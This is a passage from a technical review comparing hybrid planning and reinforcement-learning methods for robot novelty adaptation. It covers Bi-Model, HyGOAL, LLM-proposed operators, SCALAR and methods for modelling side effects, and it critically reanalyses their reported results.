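The hybrid systems did better. The table gives the average steps to adapt, in thousands, followed by the success rate after training. The Bi-Model figures come from *Breaking Task Impasses Quickly* (Lorang, 2026), a short summary of the group's work that describes its results as preliminary. LTL&GO is a baseline that derives staged rewards from the original planning model and uses sensor readings to define its low-level goals.

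| Novelty | Bi-Model | HyGOAL | RAPid-Learn | LTL&GO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 290 (76%) | 398 (41%) | 478 (18%) | 416 (21%) |
| Elevated | 98 (100%) | 166 (91%) | 214 (84%) | 162 (76%) |
| Obstacle | 385 (71%) | 390 (38%) | 362 (66%) | 500 (4%) |
| Locked door | 210 (92%) | 138 (90%) | 294 (72%) | 396 (21%) |
| Light off | 290 (80%) | 264 (80%) | 310 (73%) | 416 (23%) |

Bi-Model's main advantage is reliability. Its success rate was the highest on four novelties and equal to HyGOAL's on the fifth. Its lead over HyGOAL was largest on the hole and the obstacle, where HyGOAL succeeded about 40% of the time.

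The claims about speed are less well supported. The 2025 paper reports that Bi-Model adapted faster than the other hybrid systems on four of the five novelties, but in the 2026 figures it was the fastest on only two, the hole and the elevated bin. Lorang counts 11 faster results among 15 comparisons for the group's three systems, but his table gives that total only if Bi-Model has two of them and two ties in the driving tests count as faster. The 2025 paper also states that Bi-Model converged 20% faster than HyGOAL, partly because it needs less computation, but Bi-Model's average step counts are only 6% lower when added up over the five novelties.

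The HyGOAL paper claims the best speed and success rate on four of the five novelties. The success rates support this, but LTL&GO was slightly faster on the elevated bin. HyGOAL's clearest lead over RAPid-Learn was on the locked door, where it needed less than half as many steps. On the elevated bin and the light, it led RAPid-Learn by fewer than 50,000 steps, while the standard deviations ranged from 116,000 to 148,000.

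The runs also varied widely, which the averages don't show. On the hole task, HyGOAL's success rate was 41% with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so most runs learned the task either almost completely or hardly at all. Failed runs count as 500,000 steps, however many they would have needed. If six of the ten runs failed, the other four took about 245,000 steps on average.

### Why the locked door favours HyGOAL

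HyGOAL adapted to the locked door in 138,000 steps, compared with 210,000 for Bi-Model. Bi-Model's planner can include "unlock the door" in a plan only after the arm has moved through the sensor zone and the detector has reported the change. That rarely happens by chance, and until it does, the staged rewards can't lead the arm to the lock. HyGOAL can pursue a change as a goal before it has an operator for that change.

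Lorang and colleagues also tested Bi-Model with only the curiosity reward and with only the staged rewards, and each version did worse than the two combined. Staged rewards alone did poorly on the locked door, for the reason just given, and on the obstacle, where the detector found too few changes to produce useful operators. Curiosity alone had trouble with the hole, whose shape is hard to predict and whose position varies slightly at random. It also distracted the agent when the light went out. The sensors return flat readings until the arm restores the light, then suddenly produce a lot of new information, so the agent kept exploring when it should have been placing the can.

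### Starting from an earlier policy

Lorang and colleagues designed HyGOAL to make old knowledge reusable, and they tested this by starting each new policy from the weights of the last one. This mostly lowered HyGOAL's success rate, which fell from 91% to 51% on the elevated bin, from 90% to 51% on the locked door and from 80% to 30% with the light off, though it rose from 41% to 61% on the hole. They attribute such losses to policies first having to unlearn what they learned before. The tests don't show whether practice with one object helps with another, since every novelty involves the same can.

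Transfer did help LTL&GO with objects that had moved. Starting from its earlier policy, it solved the hole in every run after an average of 46,000 steps and adapted to the elevated bin in 90,000, with 86% success. Bi-Model was the fastest system in the table on these two novelties, at 290,000 and 98,000 steps, but its published comparisons use baselines without transfer. With transfer included, another system was faster on every novelty, although Bi-Model was still more reliable on the elevated bin.

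Lorang and colleagues write that Bi-Model still needs tens of thousands of steps to adapt, but the 2026 figures are higher, from 98,000 to 385,000. A physical arm could hardly run that many training steps, and a simulator may not help. In their work on driving, they point out that a robot cannot assume its simulator includes a change it has just encountered, because a change already in the simulator would not be a novelty. They propose that the robot should model part of the novelty, learn a rough policy in simulation, and finish training with a few real-world trials.

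## Operators proposed by a language model and learned by reinforcement

Bi-Model can't plan to unlock a door until the arm has unlocked it once by accident. A person would guess straight away that a closed drawer needs opening, and a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can often produce the same guess. In *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning and LLM-guided Reinforcement*, Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model write the missing operator first, then use reinforcement learning to search for a behaviour that fits it. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on Bi-Model.

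The system deals with one kind of novelty, in which a new object appears that the planner has no operator for handling. In the hardest test, a robot arm has to make coffee, but the coffee pod is inside a closed drawer and the arm only has an operator for picking pods up from the table.

### Search-and-prompt

Lu and colleagues call their planning procedure search-and-prompt. It is a breadth-first search that starts from the current fluent state and does the following at each state:

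1. It gives the language model the state, the goal and the existing operators, and asks for at most one missing operator that could run there. It samples five answers and keeps the most common one.
2. It adds this operator to the planner's list, and the planner searches for a plan from that state to the goal.
3. If there is a plan, the search ends. If not, the system works out which states the available operators lead to, including the new operator, and adds those states to the queue.

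Getting a pod out of the drawer requires two new operators. Suppose the language model first proposes *open-drawer*. The planner still finds no plan, because no operator takes a pod out of a drawer. The system then predicts the state in which the drawer is open and queries the language model again from that state. If the language model now proposes *pick-up-from-drawer*, the plan is complete before the arm moves.

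The planner checks only that the goal would follow if the new operator worked as described. It would accept an operator called *make-coffee* whose only effect is a finished cup of coffee, and the learner would then have to learn the entire task. Only the prompt and the vote guard against such proposals.

A majority vote among the language model's answers helps only if the model is usually right. If each answer were independently correct 80% of the time, the majority of five would be correct 94% of the time. If each were correct 40% of the time and the wrong answers agreed with each other, the majority would be correct 32% of the time.

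### Writing the operator

The language model supplies the operator's name, the objects it involves and its effects, listed in the order in which they should happen. The system fills in the preconditions by copying every current fluent that mentions one of those objects. For *open-drawer*, Lu and colleagues give this example:

| Part of the operator | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| object | drawer1 | language model |
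| preconditions | drawer1 is not open; the gripper does not hold drawer1 | current fluents |
| effects, in order | the gripper holds drawer1; drawer1 is open | language model |

The system then replaces drawer1 with a variable that stands for any drawer. This lets the planner use the operator on every drawer, although the policy was trained on only one.

This rule gives much shorter preconditions than HyGOAL's, which fix the value of every fluent in the model, but it can leave out a necessary condition. "The gripper is empty" doesn't mention the drawer, so if the drawer is the only object the language model names, the operator won't require an empty gripper. The planner could then produce a plan in which the arm has to open a drawer while holding a cup.

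### Ordered effects as sub-goals

The listed effects become sub-goals, and training adds them one at a time. In the first phase, the arm earns rewards only for grasping the drawer. In the second, it also earns rewards for opening the drawer.

Between sub-goals, the arm receives a shaping reward, a small payment for progress. The language model writes the code for this reward, which returns a number $f$ between −1 and 1. When the first $k$ effects hold and the next one is unlocked but not yet true, the reward for a step is

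$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 10^i + 10^k f$$

Once all $n$ effects hold, only the sum is left, with $k = n$. For the drawer this gives:

| State of the drawer | Reward in phase 1 | Reward in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| not grasped | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| grasped but closed | 10 | 0 to 20 |
| grasped and open | 10 | 110 |
| open but not grasped | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

In the second phase, $f$ is the distance the handle moves away from the cabinet during the step, divided by the furthest the gripper can move in one step. If the gripper can move 2 cm and the handle comes out by 1 cm, $f$ is 0.5 and the reward is 15. Pushing the handle back in by 1 cm gives a reward of 5. The two rewards average 10, the same as the reward for holding the handle still, so the arm gains nothing by moving the drawer back and forth.

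The last row of the table shows a drawback of ordering the effects. If the arm opens the drawer and then lets go, its reward drops from 110 to at most 1, so it learns to finish while still holding the handle. That matches the operator's description, but the arm must next pick up the pod. If the language model proposes *pick-up-from-drawer* in this predicted state and names the drawer as one of the operator's objects, the system will copy "the gripper holds the drawer" into the preconditions.

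The published algorithm also gives the reward on every step, not just when an effect first becomes true. If the episode ended as soon as the drawer was open, an arm that held the handle for twelve steps would receive 120 before opening the drawer, more than the 110 for opening it. The reward only makes sense if the episode continues after success, with each further step worth 110. The high success rates suggest that the episode does continue.

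### Competing reward functions

Code written by a language model can crash or reward the wrong movement. Lu and colleagues therefore ask the model for three versions of the shaping function and train a separate learner with each, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. They discard any version that crashes, and every 200,000 steps they drop the learner with the lowest success rate on the current sub-goal.

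They rank the learners by success rather than reward, so a reward function that gives large rewards for useless movements has no advantage. This comparison is of little use, though, if no learner has succeeded by the first cut.

When a phase ends, the system keeps the best policy and its reward function. The language model then writes three new reward functions for the next sub-goal, reusing the winning code for earlier sub-goals. If the 200,000 steps are counted per learner, reducing three learners to one takes a million steps in total, 600,000 before the first cut and 400,000 before the second. A phase can end sooner if a learner masters the sub-goal.

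The closest earlier system, according to Lu and colleagues, is *LEAGUE++*, from a 2024 workshop paper, which also combined planning, reinforcement learning and language models. It used one reward function per skill and assumed that the planner already had every operator it needed. In later work along the same line, *Continual Robot Learning via Language-Guided Skill Acquisition*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) reused learned skills to speed up learning in new tasks and ran their system on a physical robot. Lu and colleagues have so far tested theirs only in simulation.

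### Results in the kitchen, nut-assembly and coffee domains

The first experiment tested whether the system could find the missing operators. OpenAI's o3 model proposed operators. The baseline was a PPO agent that explored for up to a million steps to find a plannable state, from which one could derive an operator, as in SPOTTER. Each method had ten runs per domain.

| Domain | New object | Search-and-prompt | Exploration |
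|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a lid on the pot | 10 of 10, in 75 seconds | 10 of 10, in 86 seconds |
| Nut assembly | a round peg holding the nut | 10 of 10, in 121 seconds | 0 of 10, in over 7 hours |
| Coffee, box | an open box holding the pod | 10 of 10, in 45 seconds | 0 of 10, in over 7 hours |
| Coffee, drawer | a closed drawer holding the pod | 7 of 10, in 682 seconds | 0 of 10, in over 7 hours |

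Exploration succeeded only in the kitchen, where the arm can knock the lid off by chance. The arm is very unlikely to open a drawer and lift out a pod by chance.

The times are not directly comparable because an exploring agent that finds a plannable state has physically reached it, whereas search-and-prompt produces a description and the agent still has to learn the behaviour. Lu and colleagues also didn't test Bi-Model, whose curiosity reward is meant to make this kind of exploration less random.

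According to the paper's discussion, the planner identified the missing operators in all domains. However, it failed in three of the ten runs of the drawer task, the only task that needed two new operators. With so few runs, the true success rate on that task could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%.

The second experiment tested how well the arm learned the five new operators. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the reward functions. One baseline received a reward only when all the effects held. The other, a reward machine, received the bonus for each sub-goal but no shaping reward. The guided learner's success rate, averaged over ten random seeds, was above 90% on most operators.

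The guided learner beat both baselines on all five operators, with p-values below 0.05. For the box and the two drawer operators, the comparison with the reward machine gave p = 0.001, the lowest value a one-sided test on ten pairs can produce, which means the guided learner was ahead in every pair. The evidence is weaker for lifting the lid (p = 0.031) and for taking the nut off the peg (p = 0.011). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the 15 success-rate tests in the table, which would require a p-value of about 0.003.

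The reward-machine comparison shows that bonuses alone were not enough for the harder operators. The support for using three reward functions is less direct, because it comes from training curves in which some candidates did worse than others, not from a test against a version of the system with only one. Part of the guided learner's lead may also come from being the best of three attempts, if each baseline had only one.

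### What the description leaves out

Unlike SPOTTER's operators, those proposed by a language model rely on the frame assumption that anything not listed in their effects stays unchanged. The language model generates those effects before anyone has seen the behaviour.

The language model can easily omit an effect. For *pick-up-from-open-box*, it might list "the gripper holds the pod" but not "the pod is no longer in the box". The arm can then learn the behaviour perfectly and earn the full reward, but the planner will still treat the pod as being in the box afterwards. No later step compares the operator with what the arm did.

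Side effects on other objects are harder to assess. Lu and colleagues write that the function that checks an effect accepts it only if it occurs "without unintended changes to other entities". In their algorithm, however, this function receives only the effect and the current fluents, not the fluents from the start of the episode, so it can't detect what has changed. At most, it can enforce fixed rules, such as "the cup must be upright".

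Suppose the arm knocks over a cup while pulling the drawer open. If a rule covers the cup, the opening doesn't count and the arm earns at most 20 on that step. Without such a rule, it earns 110 whether or not the cup falls. These rules have the same limits as the rules Vats and colleagues set for their cluttered shelf.

An unlisted change can also leave the system stuck. After running a new behaviour, the agent goes straight on to the next operator in the plan. If that operator fails, the agent resets the environment and calls search-and-prompt again, but the prompt contains no record of the failure. The faulty operator already has an executor, so the agent doesn't retrain it. If the language model repeats its proposals, the same failure can recur until the agent reaches its limit on attempts.

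### Fluents and categories supplied in advance

Lu and colleagues assume that the existing fluents can describe the missing operators, and that the robot can recognise what kind of thing the new object is. In the drawer task, the robot already has a fluent for whether a container is open, but it must recognise that the drawer is a container and detect whether it is open. The method would struggle with the rubber tree task in RAPid-Learn, because the planning model there has no fluent for standing in front of a placed tap.

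The method also requires a language model with some knowledge of the object, so Lu and colleagues restrict their work to common household items. They mention future work on inventing new fluents with vision-language models.

ReSYNC, a system by Li and colleagues, learns such fluents from experience. This is difficult because the same data can fit more than one fluent. If a robot has only opened drawers to take out a hammer, its data fits "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" equally well. ReSYNC separates the two by generating simulated practice situations where the drawer is open but empty.

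The same study also tested a planner built on GPT-5.4, which handles text and images, and gave it the same recovery skills. On new drawer tasks after the first stage of training, the GPT-5.4 planner succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 96% for ReSYNC. General knowledge about drawers evidently did not make up for the lack of operators based on the robot's own experience, at least with only one example in the prompt.

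### Correcting the operator after training

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, also has a language model write operators and uses PPO to learn them. But it treats each operator as a hypothesis and corrects it once the agent has some experience.

The test environment is Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Given the game's manual, the language model proposes operators with quantities, such as how much iron making a pickaxe uses up. After the agent's first successes at a new skill, the language model compares the operator with records of those successes and revises its preconditions and effects. If the operator changes, the system discards the partly trained policy and restarts training.

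The language model needs the whole record of an attempt, not just its start and end. Suppose a pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, but the plan supplies two. Sometimes the agent picks up a third piece nearby and succeeds. From the starting state, two pieces would seem to be enough, but the full record shows the agent collecting the third.

The language model first estimated that getting a diamond would take 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, and the system corrected this to 9, 5 and 1. After a billion frames of training, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88% of episodes, compared with 67% without the corrections and 47% for the best learner without operators.

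Correcting the operators also helped when the game's rules changed. Doubling the iron needed for a pickaxe cut SCALAR's success rate to 5% with the old operator, but the rate was 86% with the corrected one.

SCALAR still doesn't check everything its operators describe. A skill counts as finished when its positive effects hold, and Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that what it uses up is "only assumed correct". They reduce the problem by training skills in sequence. The learner judges each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better it turned out than expected:

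$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the difference between the outcome of step $k$ and what the agent expected, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much later steps count. The sum continues past the end of the skill. If the agent rushes to collect iron and ends up badly hurt next to an enemy, the next skill is likely to fail, which lowers the advantage of the actions that led there. Lu and colleagues' reward covers one operator at a time, so it doesn't account for this kind of effect on later operators.

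Like RAPid-Learn's penalty for dead ends, this does not discourage damage that would matter only for a different goal.

Training only what the operators list has another drawback. SCALAR reached the game's dungeon in 58% of episodes, while the ordinary learners reached it in 77% to 97%. Fighting isn't a precondition for entering the dungeon, so SCALAR never practised it, whereas the other learners earned rewards for fighting and became better at surviving.

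### Language models in other roles

A language model can also label skills after the agent has learned them. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores until a fluent changes, records the change as an operator and trains a policy for it. The language model's label, such as "from coffee to office", lets the agent find the skill again for a similar task. A mistake by the language model can lead the agent to retrieve the wrong skill, but it can't add a false effect to an operator.

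The office world has only four fluents, which cover holding and delivering coffee and mail, so the operators can't represent that the agent has bumped into a plant. Instead, a user writes a rule such as "do not pass through plants", and the language model turns it into a check that runs while the agent acts.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, question whether the learning stage is needed. They give a coding agent the source code of an environment, and the agent writes the controller as a program. It can test and revise the program, but it does not train a policy. Across several benchmarks, including MiniGrid, where Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER, these programs matched or beat reinforcement learning with much less experience. Some worked without any trial runs.

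A physical robot has no source code for an unfamiliar drawer, but Lu and colleagues suggest that it could reconstruct the scene in a simulator and train there. If the reconstruction were accurate enough for training, a coding agent could also read its code, and might be able to write the controller without the hundreds of thousands of practice steps.

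## Two methods that model what a learned behaviour also changes

An operator can describe a learned behaviour incorrectly even when the behaviour achieves the intended effect. SPOTTER lists only the effects that the rest of its plan needs, HyGOAL and Bi-Model list changes they have observed, and a language model guesses the effects. Two older papers address the missing effects directly. *Using ILP to Improve Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Reid and Ryan, 2000) has an agent learn to predict when its behaviours will have side effects. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) shows how to derive a complete operator from a skill, given the variables that the skill changes.

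Neither method creates a new behaviour to get past an impasse. In Reid and Ryan's system, a person writes the operators and the agent learns only how to carry them out, while Konidaris and colleagues' agent starts with finished skills. Both methods could still help describe a new behaviour accurately once a hybrid system has acquired it after an impasse.

### Written operators, learned policies

Ryan and Pendrith, in *RL-TOPS* (1998), split a complex task into simple behaviours that an agent could learn separately and reuse. They called each one a reinforcement-learnt teleo-operator, after the teleo-operators Nils Nilsson had used to describe robot behaviours by their preconditions and effects. A designer supplies the precondition and the intended effect, and the agent learns the policy. It receives a reward for achieving the effect and a punishment if the precondition stops holding first.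 *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models* (2022) similarly defines options from planning operators and leaves the low-level behaviour to reinforcement learning.

The planner works backwards from the goal and builds a tree of situations, each with a behaviour to run there. Reid and Ryan tested this in the Mudworld, a 60-by-60 grid divided into seven rooms. The agent starts clean in Room 2, and its goal is to be clean in Room 6. It has sixteen behaviours, each for moving from one room to an adjacent one. A strip of mud lies in Room 4, and only the water in Room 6 washes it off.

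One branch of the tree looks like this:

| Behaviour | What the planner requires before it |
|---|---|
| go from Room 5 to Room 6 | in Room 5, clean |
| go from Room 4 to Room 5 | in Room 4, clean |
| go from Room 1 to Room 4 | in Room 1, clean |

No behaviour mentions mud, so under the frame assumption the planner carries "clean" back from the goal to every row.

Another branch leads through Room 7, and the planner rates the two exits from Room 4 equally. But an agent in the upper half of Room 4 gets muddy on the way to Room 7, and an agent in the lower half gets muddy on the way to Room 5. The planner can't distinguish these situations because it describes both only as "in Room 4".

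### Learning when a side effect happens

For a behaviour $A$ and a condition $G$ that the plan needs, Reid and Ryan define the states that lead to a side effect:

$$\mathrm{cause}(A, G) = \{\, s : G \text{ holds in } s \text{, and a successful run of } A \text{ from } s \text{ ends with } G \text{ false} \,\}$$

If the planner knows this set, it can use $A$ only where the frame assumption is true:

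$$\mathrm{pre}(A) \wedge G \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{cause}(A, G)$$

An agent that only remembered each state in which something went wrong would have to step into the mud from every cell before it could avoid doing so. Reid and Ryan instead used inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules separating positive examples from negative ones. Scott Benson's TRAIL had already used it in 1996 to learn the preconditions of behaviours, but handled side effects only with simple statistics.

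Their system has three parts that run at the same time:

1. The actor carries out the behaviours and improves their policies. It also watches the conditions that the plan relies on. If one stops holding while a behaviour runs, the actor labels the states that led up to that moment as positive examples. When a behaviour succeeds with the condition intact, it labels the states along the way as negative examples.
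2. The reflector looks for rules that fit the examples.
3. The planner rebuilds its tree with the new rules and passes it to the actor.

One walk of ten steps into the mud therefore supplies ten positive examples. The labelling is also stricter than the definition because it counts temporary lapses. In the paper's sample trace, a condition fails for one step but is true again when the behaviour ends successfully. This run has no side effect by the definition, yet the three states before the lapse are labelled as positive examples. The states before an agent put down a key would also be labelled positive, even if it picked the key up again.

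Learning the rules and the policies together is difficult because the policies are random at first, so the agent often wanders into the mud on routes where a trained policy would stay clean. Reid and Ryan used a rule learner called Lime, which tolerates such noise. They also made the reflector wait for at least 100 positive and 1,000 negative examples of a side effect. When the reflector relearns a rule, it keeps whichever of the old and new versions is more accurate on the stored examples.

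In one run, the reflector found these two rules for a clean agent, with rows numbered from the top of the grid:

- Going to Room 5 from below row 30 makes the agent muddy.
- Going to Room 7 from above row 38 makes the agent muddy.

The first rule matches the one Reid and Ryan would have written themselves. The second is too broad, because its boundary should be row 29. Together, the two rules exclude both exits in rows 31 to 37 of Room 4, although one exit is safe.

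The reflector also learned what Reid and Ryan call "causes of causes". Once the planner has to keep the agent out of the states where going to Room 7 is dangerous, avoiding those states becomes a condition that a behaviour can violate. The reflector learned that leaving Room 1 puts the agent in those states, and that leaving Room 3 does the same for the exit to Room 5. With these rules, the planner can choose a route two rooms ahead.

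### Results in the Mudworld

Reid and Ryan compared their system with a version without a reflector and with a single policy for the whole task. They ran each method 20 times, with 10,000 trials per run. The table gives the range of average trial lengths over the last 500 trials of each run.

| Method | Steps per trial at the end |
|---|---|
| single policy | 65 to 75 |
| separate behaviours, with reflector | 80 to 117 |
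| separate behaviours, no reflector | 118 to 135 |

(A caption in the paper attaches the last two ranges to the wrong methods. The text and the conclusions fit the order given here.)

Predicting side effects clearly improved the plans, but not reliably. Fourteen of the 20 runs with a reflector ended between 80 and 90 steps, but three were statistically no better than the best run without one. Reid and Ryan put this down to the reflector sometimes finding poor rules.

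The reflector had no clear effect on the speed of learning. Dividing the task into behaviours made learning faster, and the single policy needed almost five times as many steps to reach the same level. But the single policy ended with shorter routes because it could optimise the whole journey. A behaviour for leaving Room 2 heads for the nearest door, even when another door would be better for the rest of the trip.

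The improvement is larger than the world's design would suggest. Reid and Ryan estimate that a muddy route adds about 20 steps, but most runs with a reflector were at least 28 steps shorter than the best run without one. This may be because none of the sixteen behaviours has the water as its target, so a muddy agent in Room 6 has no direct way to get clean.

The Mudworld is also a favourable test. Reid and Ryan chose it because its side effects are obvious and matter for the goal, and a rule about one coordinate is enough to predict them. They hoped to apply the method to learning to fly an aircraft, but expected it would be hard to find a rule learner that could handle the side effects there. Two years later, in *Using Abstract Models of Behaviours to Automatically Generate Reinforcement Learning Hierarchies*, Ryan (2002) used symbolic behaviour models to build the hierarchy itself.

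### Deriving the symbols from the skills

Reid and Ryan's agent adds exceptions to descriptions that a person wrote in terms chosen by a person. Konidaris and colleagues start without such descriptions or terms. Their agent has a set of skills in the form of options, and they ask what it would need to know to judge whether a sequence of these skills is certain to work.

Take a plan with two skills, $o_1$ and $o_2$, that starts somewhere in a set of states $Z$. The agent can check it as follows:

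1. It tests whether every state in $Z$ is one where $o_1$ can start.
2. It works out the image of $Z$, which is the set of all states where $o_1$ might end.
3. It tests whether every state in the image is one where $o_2$ can start.

If a single state fails a test, the plan might get stuck. The goal can be treated in the same way, as a final skill that can start only in goal states. Konidaris and colleagues prove that the starting states and the images are necessary and sufficient for judging every possible plan. Any symbols the planner uses must therefore name sets of this kind. For example, "the door is open" names the set of all sensor readings from which a robot can reach into the cupboard.

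The image is the hard part, because a skill's end state can depend on its starting state in any way at all. It becomes manageable if the skill drives some variables to a fixed target and leaves the rest alone. A robot that puts a cup on a shelf changes the position of its arm and of the cup, but not of the other objects in the room. Konidaris and colleagues call the list of variables that a skill changes its mask. The image is then

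$$\mathrm{Image}(X, o) = \mathrm{Effect}(o)\ \cap\ \mathrm{Project}(X, \mathrm{mask}(o))$$

$\mathrm{Effect}(o)$ contains every state where the skill can end, from any starting state. $\mathrm{Project}$ takes the set of possible starting states $X$ and removes every restriction on the variables in the mask, while keeping what was known about the others. The frame assumption therefore applies to exactly the variables the skill doesn't change.

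### Clearing the door, step by step

Suppose an agent has learned to carry a ball from in front of a locked door to a corner of the room, and always ends up standing beside it. The mask contains the positions of the agent and the ball. Suppose also that the agent has just put a key down at either the north wall or the south wall, and is standing next to it. The planner doesn't know which wall, so it has to allow for two starting states:

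| | Agent | Ball | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before, case 1 | beside the key | at the door | north wall | locked |
| before, case 2 | beside the key | at the door | south wall | locked |
| after, case 1 | beside the ball | corner | north wall | locked |
| after, case 2 | beside the ball | corner | south wall | locked |

The formula gives the last two rows without running the skill. Projection removes everything known about the agent and the ball, which leaves the facts that the key is at one of the two walls and the door is locked. The effects then put the ball in the corner and the agent beside it.

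At the level of symbols, each fact falls into one of these cases:

| Symbol | Variables | What clearing the door does to it |
|---|---|---|
| the agent is beside the ball in the corner | agent, ball | makes it true |
| the ball is at the door | ball | makes it false |
| the agent is beside the key, at the north or south wall | agent, key | replaces it with "the key is at the north or south wall" |
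| the door is locked | door | leaves it true |

The third row shows what Konidaris and colleagues call a side effect. The skill has changed one of the two variables that the symbol depends on, so the planner drops that part and keeps the rest. Nilsson and Fikes handled similar cases in STRIPS by having the designer link derived facts to basic ones, whereas here the mask determines what to drop.

If the operator listed only "the door is not blocked", the planner's predicted state would still have the agent beside the key. The planner could then plan to pick up the key at once, and the attempt would fail. With the derived operator, the planner rejects this plan because neither possible end state has the agent beside the key. It accepts a plan to walk to the key first if the walking skill works with the key at either wall.

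The predicted states after one skill are exactly the possible ones, so the prediction for the next skill starts from the correct set of states. Predictions therefore stay correct for a plan of any length. Konidaris and colleagues call such a model sound.

### The data and assumptions behind the guarantee

The method of Konidaris and colleagues takes the mask as an input. The simplest way to find the mask is to run the skill repeatedly and compare every variable before and after each run. This finds regular changes quickly but can miss rare ones. If a door-clearing behaviour nudges the key in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that the nudge never occurs in 20 runs ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), and it takes about 60 runs to reduce that chance to 5%.

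The formula handles an occasional nudge to the key poorly, even after the agent has observed one. If the mask omits the key, the planner wrongly treats it as fixed. Including the key is safer, but the planner then ignores its previous position and allows for every place it has ever ended up. This discards information, much as SPOTTER does with the fluents its learned operators don't mention.

The agent can split a skill into several when its outcome depends on the starting point. In the paper's example, "walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms, so it becomes a separate skill for each door. A door-clearing policy might drop the ball on the left when it starts from the right, and on the right otherwise, so it could be split in two. Splitting works well when there are few outcomes, but a policy that leaves the ball in 20 different cells could need 20 operators.

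The agent also has to learn where each skill can start and where it ends. It can tell whether a skill is available in its current state, but it has no list of all such states and must generalise from experience. Konidaris and colleagues extend the method to uncertain outcomes by replacing sets of states with probability distributions. The agent then learns the model by classification and by estimating distributions from samples. A physical robot used this version to build its own symbols from point clouds, map locations and joint angles. One symbol represented the cupboard door being open, and the robot needed this symbol to predict whether it could pick up the bottle inside.

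The model can also become too large. The method groups variables that the same skills change, such as the two coordinates of the ball. If a skill sets several groups to values that depend on each other, the planner needs a symbol for every combination of those groups that later skills might leave unchanged. Ten such groups could require about a thousand symbols for one skill. Konidaris and colleagues describe the worst case as "potentially disastrous" and expect the method to work best when most groups are independent.

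This was true in their playroom domain, where an agent with an eye, a hand and a marker interacts with five objects. The state has 33 features, 30 of which are horizontal and vertical distances between the agent's three effectors and the objects. Moving the hand to the ball changes the hand's horizontal and vertical distances from all five objects, so the mask contains ten features, and the operator has to cancel any earlier fact about the hand being over something else. Konidaris and colleagues built this model by hand to demonstrate the procedure, and a standard planner solved the task in milliseconds.

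The playroom also shows how they relax the guarantee. The hand's exact stopping point depends on the direction it came from, so the formula gives a slightly wrong position. The planner still evaluates every plan correctly as long as no skill depends on the difference, and goals count as skills here. If a later goal required the hand to be on the left side of a button, the same model could accept a plan that leaves it on the right.

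### What each method would catch

The two methods would notice different things about a learned door-clearing behaviour:

| What the behaviour also does | Learned side-effect rules | Masks and effect sets |
|---|---|---|
| drops the ball in a second doorway when it starts from the south | learns a rule for southern starts, if a plan needs that doorway clear | records where the ball ends, after splitting the skill by starting point |
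| always leaves the agent facing the ball | records it only if a plan needs the agent to face something else | records it as an effect |
| moves a spare box that no current plan uses | collects no examples | adds the box to the mask |
| puts the key down and picks it up again | may count it as a side effect | records no change if the key is back in the same state |
| scratches the door, which no sensor detects | misses it | misses it |

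For an agent with changing goals, the most important difference is how the methods treat the spare box. Reid and Ryan's actor monitors only the conditions that the planner needs, so it would start collecting examples about the box only when a new goal involved it, and by then the agent might have moved the box many times. A mask covers every variable the agent can sense, whatever the current goal. It can also capture changes that a designer's fluents don't distinguish, such as a ball rolling from one open cell to another.

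The rules have an advantage when it is easy to state how a side effect depends on the situation. If the agent knocks the key aside only when the key lies next to the ball, a single rule covers every such position, including ones the agent hasn't tried. The method of Konidaris and colleagues would have to split the skill and learn separate starting states for each part.

Changes that happen every time are a problem for the reflector, which needs 1,000 negative examples before it starts. If clearing the door always leaves the agent facing the ball, no run of that behaviour is a negative example. The negative examples might come from other behaviours, since some of the rules the reflector learned in the Mudworld cover several behaviours.

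Neither method trains the behaviour itself to avoid side effects. In the Mudworld, the reward for going from Room 4 to Room 7 depends only on arriving there, so the agent still learns the same muddy route, but the planner stops using it from the upper half of the room. This helps only if the planner has another way to reach the goal. If every available method of clearing the door pushed the key out of reach, a planner with an accurate model would find no way to reach the goal, and the agent would need a different policy.

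## How much experience the systems need

The hybrid systems took between about 1,300 and 400,000 steps to adapt to a single change in their environment. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in what counts as a step, so the raw figures are weak evidence about which system learns fastest.

### The published figures side by side

The table covers the systems with published figures for experience. The figures for HyGOAL and Bi-Model are the averages from Lorang's 2026 summary.

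| System | Reported amount and unit | In steps | When learning stops | Environment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER | 20,000 episodes allowed for the puzzle with the missing operator | unknown | an operator's average value exceeds 0.9 | two-room grid | Q-learning: 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes |
| RAPid-Learn | 1,300 to 37,300 steps | the same | about 96 successes in 100 episodes, average reward of at least 900 | 12-by-12 crafting grid | transfer learning: 68,600 to 808,000 steps, or no convergence |
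| Bridge policy | about 150 trajectories of up to 100 steps | at most 15,000 | no fixed rule; convergence judged from learning curves | two simulated door domains | learning without a planner: slower |
| HyGOAL | 138,000 to 398,000 steps | the same | success above 80% in 20 test episodes, or 500,000 steps | simulated robot arm | pure reinforcement learning: no success in 500,000 steps |
| Bi-Model | 98,000 to 385,000 steps | the same | as for HyGOAL | simulated robot arm | as for HyGOAL |
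| Language-model-guided learner | one of three learners dropped every 200,000 steps | 200,000 to 600,000 before the first is dropped | the learner masters each sub-goal in turn | simulated robot arm | the same learner with simpler rewards: lower success |

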